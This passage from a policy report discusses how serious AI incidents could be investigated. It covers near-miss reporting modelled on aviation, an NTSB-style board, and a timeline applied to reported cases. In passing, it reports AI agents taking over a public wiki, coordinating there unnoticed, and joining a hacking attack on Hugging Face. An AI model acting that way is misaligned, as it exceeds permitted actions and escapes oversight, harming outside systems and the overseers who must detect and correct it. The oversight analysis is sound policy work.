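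Board members and officials would have to read some reports that turn out to be mistaken or trivial, and managers might complain that staff were going over their heads before giving them a chance to fix the problem. Staff could still tell their managers first, and use the channel when that has failed or when the manager is the problem. Mikita Balesni says he discussed his concerns with an OpenAI board member before the company dismissed him, so access to the board alone may not protect staff much. A dated copy with the regulator would at least make it harder to dispute what an employee had reported and when.

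### Confidential sharing of near misses

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

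The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others use it to report mistakes and close calls. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions. They then remove anything that identifies the reporter and send alerts to whoever can fix the hazard.

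The FAA will usually not fine people or suspend their licences for an inadvertent violation if they report it within 10 days, even if the agency learns of it some other way. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Some researchers they cite propose legally requiring developers to report near misses, which would produce more reports but could overwhelm the authority reading them. A voluntary system modelled on aviation's would cost less to run. A neutral organisation with a small staff could receive accounts from developers or individual employees, remove the names and warn everyone running similar tests.

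Its main benefit would be earlier detection at other companies, since Anthropic began searching its own logs only after OpenAI's July statement.

Anonymity would be much weaker than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots and only a handful of leading AI developers. If an alert described hundreds of agents attempting a hacking test, people in the field might guess the company in minutes. Protection would therefore have to come mainly from limits on how regulators and opponents in court could use a report. Companies might then try to bury incidents by sending everything through the confidential system. To limit this, the system could follow the aviation rules, under which an event that harms an outsider no longer counts as a near miss and the ordinary duties to report and notify apply.

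### A public investigation board

All of these designs leave the company with some control, at least over whether to take part. Common Dreams reports a further-reaching proposal from Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, for a federal body that can investigate serious AI incidents and compel documents and testimony. They point out that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack. As far as they know, everyone who examined it did so with OpenAI's consent.

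The obvious model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other forms of transport. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The NTSB establishes what happened, determines a probable cause and makes recommendations, which regulators and companies may reject. It cannot fine anyone or write rules.

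It can enter an accident site, examine and test equipment, and subpoena witnesses and records, and it can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena if someone refuses. By contrast, Sam Altman could decline an invitation to testify at a Senate hearing on the Hugging Face attack, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, had also asked OpenAI for information and documents by 1 October (MeriTalk, *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*). Congress can issue subpoenas too, but it has few people who could interpret transcripts from a thousand agents.

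The companies under investigation take part in the NTSB's work as "parties". The manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union may each send technical experts to help collect the facts, because the NTSB cannot employ a specialist in every engine and control system. It does not accept lawyers or insurers as party representatives. The parties can propose findings, but the NTSB's staff do the analysis and its board members vote on the cause.

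Parties to an NTSB investigation must also leave the release of information to the NTSB. In June 2024, Boeing gave reporters non-public details about a panel that had blown out of a 737 Max in flight. The NTSB then cut off Boeing's access to the information the agency was gathering, although Boeing remained a party. This rule is much narrower than a company's own rule against leaks. It protects the inquiry from a party that wants to get its version out first, and the NTSB publishes the facts itself.

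The same case shows how the NTSB's staged reports work. The panel blew out on 5 January 2024. In its preliminary report 32 days later, the NTSB said that four bolts that should have held the panel in place appeared to be missing, but it did not name a cause. In June 2025, more than 17 months after the accident, it concluded that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Airlines could therefore check for missing bolts long before the NTSB explained the management failures behind them.

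Federal law also keeps the NTSB's report on an accident, including its finding of probable cause, out of lawsuits for damages. Victims' lawyers can still use the underlying facts, including the investigators' factual reports, to build their case. The rule makes it less risky for an engineer to admit a mistake, without making the company immune. It would need some adjustment for AI. A rule copied word for word might not cover a case like California's suit against OpenAI, which seeks penalties and a court order rather than ordinary damages.

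Such a board would be expensive. The NTSB employs roughly 400 people, and an AI board would compete with very rich companies for staff. Opponents could also argue that it would duplicate the work of attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, although those bodies look for violations. People who fear prosecution tell investigators as little as they can, so an investigator who cannot punish anyone may learn more about why on-call staff let a run continue.

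### What happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried a weaker version in computer security. President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022. Its members, who were senior officials and experts from private companies, had other full-time jobs, and the board could not compel evidence.

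The US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report examined how hackers linked to China had read senior US officials' email through Microsoft's systems, and concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers obtained the signing key they used. It told the board in November 2023 that this account was inaccurate, but corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. A persistent outside body could therefore speed up a correction without a subpoena. But the board depended on Microsoft's willingness to answer, and some members had to recuse themselves because they worked for Microsoft's competitors.

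In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies. President Joe Biden had created the board by executive order, so the new administration could dismiss its members without asking Congress. By contrast, Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) by statute and gave it permanent staff. President Donald Trump still removed the NTSB's vice-chair in 2025, but the agency and its investigations continued.

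This history suggests that compulsory powers and a basis in statute matter more for an AI board than the number of famous experts who sit on it.

### What Congress has considered

Two other bills followed OpenAI's July statement. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt models, and a bipartisan House bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. As Reuters describes them, neither bill would create an investigation board. The audit bill could still help such a board, because the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, some of whom could later work on investigations.

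METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at the Senate hearing Altman declined to attend. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told senators that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems doing. According to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Painter urged the government and companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. He also warned that agents now do so much, so fast, that people often cannot supervise them in detail.

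Several senators supported more public reporting. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. These two ideas could conflict, because liability, like fines, may discourage developers from looking for incidents. One way to have both is to limit how a board's conclusions can be used in court. The senators did not agree on next steps.

### Why AI is harder to investigate than aviation

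Trade secrets are an obstacle, but aviation companies have them too. The NTSB may publish a company's confidential information when this is necessary to protect health and safety, normally after the company has had a chance to comment, so in effect a neutral board decides what to redact. An AI board could work the same way, but it would have to guard its files very closely, because stolen details of a model could be useful to any competitor or foreign government.

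The speed at which AI models are replaced is a bigger problem. An aircraft type may fly for decades, so establishing the cause of a crash can still help prevent others even if it takes 17 months. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by October OpenAI was using GPT-6.1 Sol internally. A final report on the July attack might describe models that nobody runs any more. Some causes would remain after those models were retired, such as tests full of apparently impossible tasks or on-call staff who can't tell when to stop a run. Investigators could publish their findings on those causes first and spend longer on how one model's training produced its behavior.

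Few people can investigate these incidents. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may also lack the expertise to analyse incidents in depth. Arnold and Llerena would let a federal body bring in experts such as METR. This makes sense, but those experts might then have to investigate a company whose models they had tested and judged safe.

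Aviation investigators make up for their own shortage of engineers by borrowing them from the parties to the investigation. This works partly because the parties have different interests. If a manufacturer blames the pilots, the pilots' union has a strong reason to check the claim. In an AI incident, the developer may be the only party that understands the system. Hugging Face could have served as a second party in July because it had its own logs and a motive to look closely. For an incident confined to a developer's systems, the board would need outside researchers to serve as the second party.

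### The German wiki, day by day

The table below applies the combined procedures to the wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in May and June. The events on 24 May, 21 June and 22 June are real, but the deadlines are invented. The example assumes that the visitors from OpenAI's network on 21 June understood what they saw.

| Date, 2026 | What would happen | Does it depend on OpenAI noticing? |
|---|---|---|
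| 24 May | Agents make their first edits. The system automatically stores transcripts, network logs and the model version. | No |
| June | The wiki's moderator reports the strange edits to a public board, which asks developers to check their logs. | No, but the moderator must know where to report |
| 21 June | OpenAI staff see the wiki and open an incident. All deletion of related records stops. | Yes |
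| 22 June | OpenAI stops the runs and seals a working copy of the model. | Yes |
| 24 June | OpenAI sends early facts to the regulator and tells the wiki's operator. | Yes |
| 28 June | A neutral organisation warns other developers, without naming OpenAI. | Yes |
| 1 July | Outside investigators arrive under terms agreed before the incident. | Yes |
| From late June | An employee who thinks the inquiry has stalled writes to the board of directors and the regulator. | One employee must notice; managers need not act |
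| 14 to 21 July | A neutral decision-maker rules on disputed redactions. | Yes |
| 21 July | The investigators publish interim findings. | Yes |
| 19 September | The investigators publish the causes. | Yes |

On this schedule, the public would have learned about the wiki on 21 July, 45 days before the researchers published their findings. Reuters' sources could have taken their complaint about the wider search somewhere other than Reuters. The regulator would have had the early facts 13 days before OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. That might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI's internal alert of 27 June did not prevent it. But an official who knew that agents were coordinating through a public website could have asked whether they were doing so elsewhere.

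Interim findings on 21 July would have been hard to deliver, because OpenAI was announcing its part in the Hugging Face attack that day. The people best able to explain the wiki were probably the ones trying to shut down the other agents. Outside investigators already at work on 1 July would have helped, though they would still have needed OpenAI's engineers to answer questions.

If the visitors on 21 June did not recognise what they saw, nobody else at OpenAI noticed, and the moderator's report led to no action, the process would start on 4 September, when the researchers published. With the same intervals, early facts would be due on 7 September, interim findings on 4 October and the causes on 3 December. By 4 September, the first transcripts would have been 103 days old. Under a 30-day storage limit, all the wiki transcripts would have been deleted by late July.

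A rule that lets an outsider's report trigger a deadline would therefore help with agents that leave public traces, if the company has kept its records. It would not have helped with the Medicare portal, where no outsider had seen anything to report. For such cases, the company has to search its own logs even without a reason for suspicion.

Sidhu and colleagues suggest that companies set targets for their average time to detect an incident and face consequences, such as an outside audit, for missing them. But such an average makes a thorough search look slow. A fixed schedule of searches would avoid this. An auditor could check that the searches were thorough by planting a few staged incidents in the logs and counting how many the company found.
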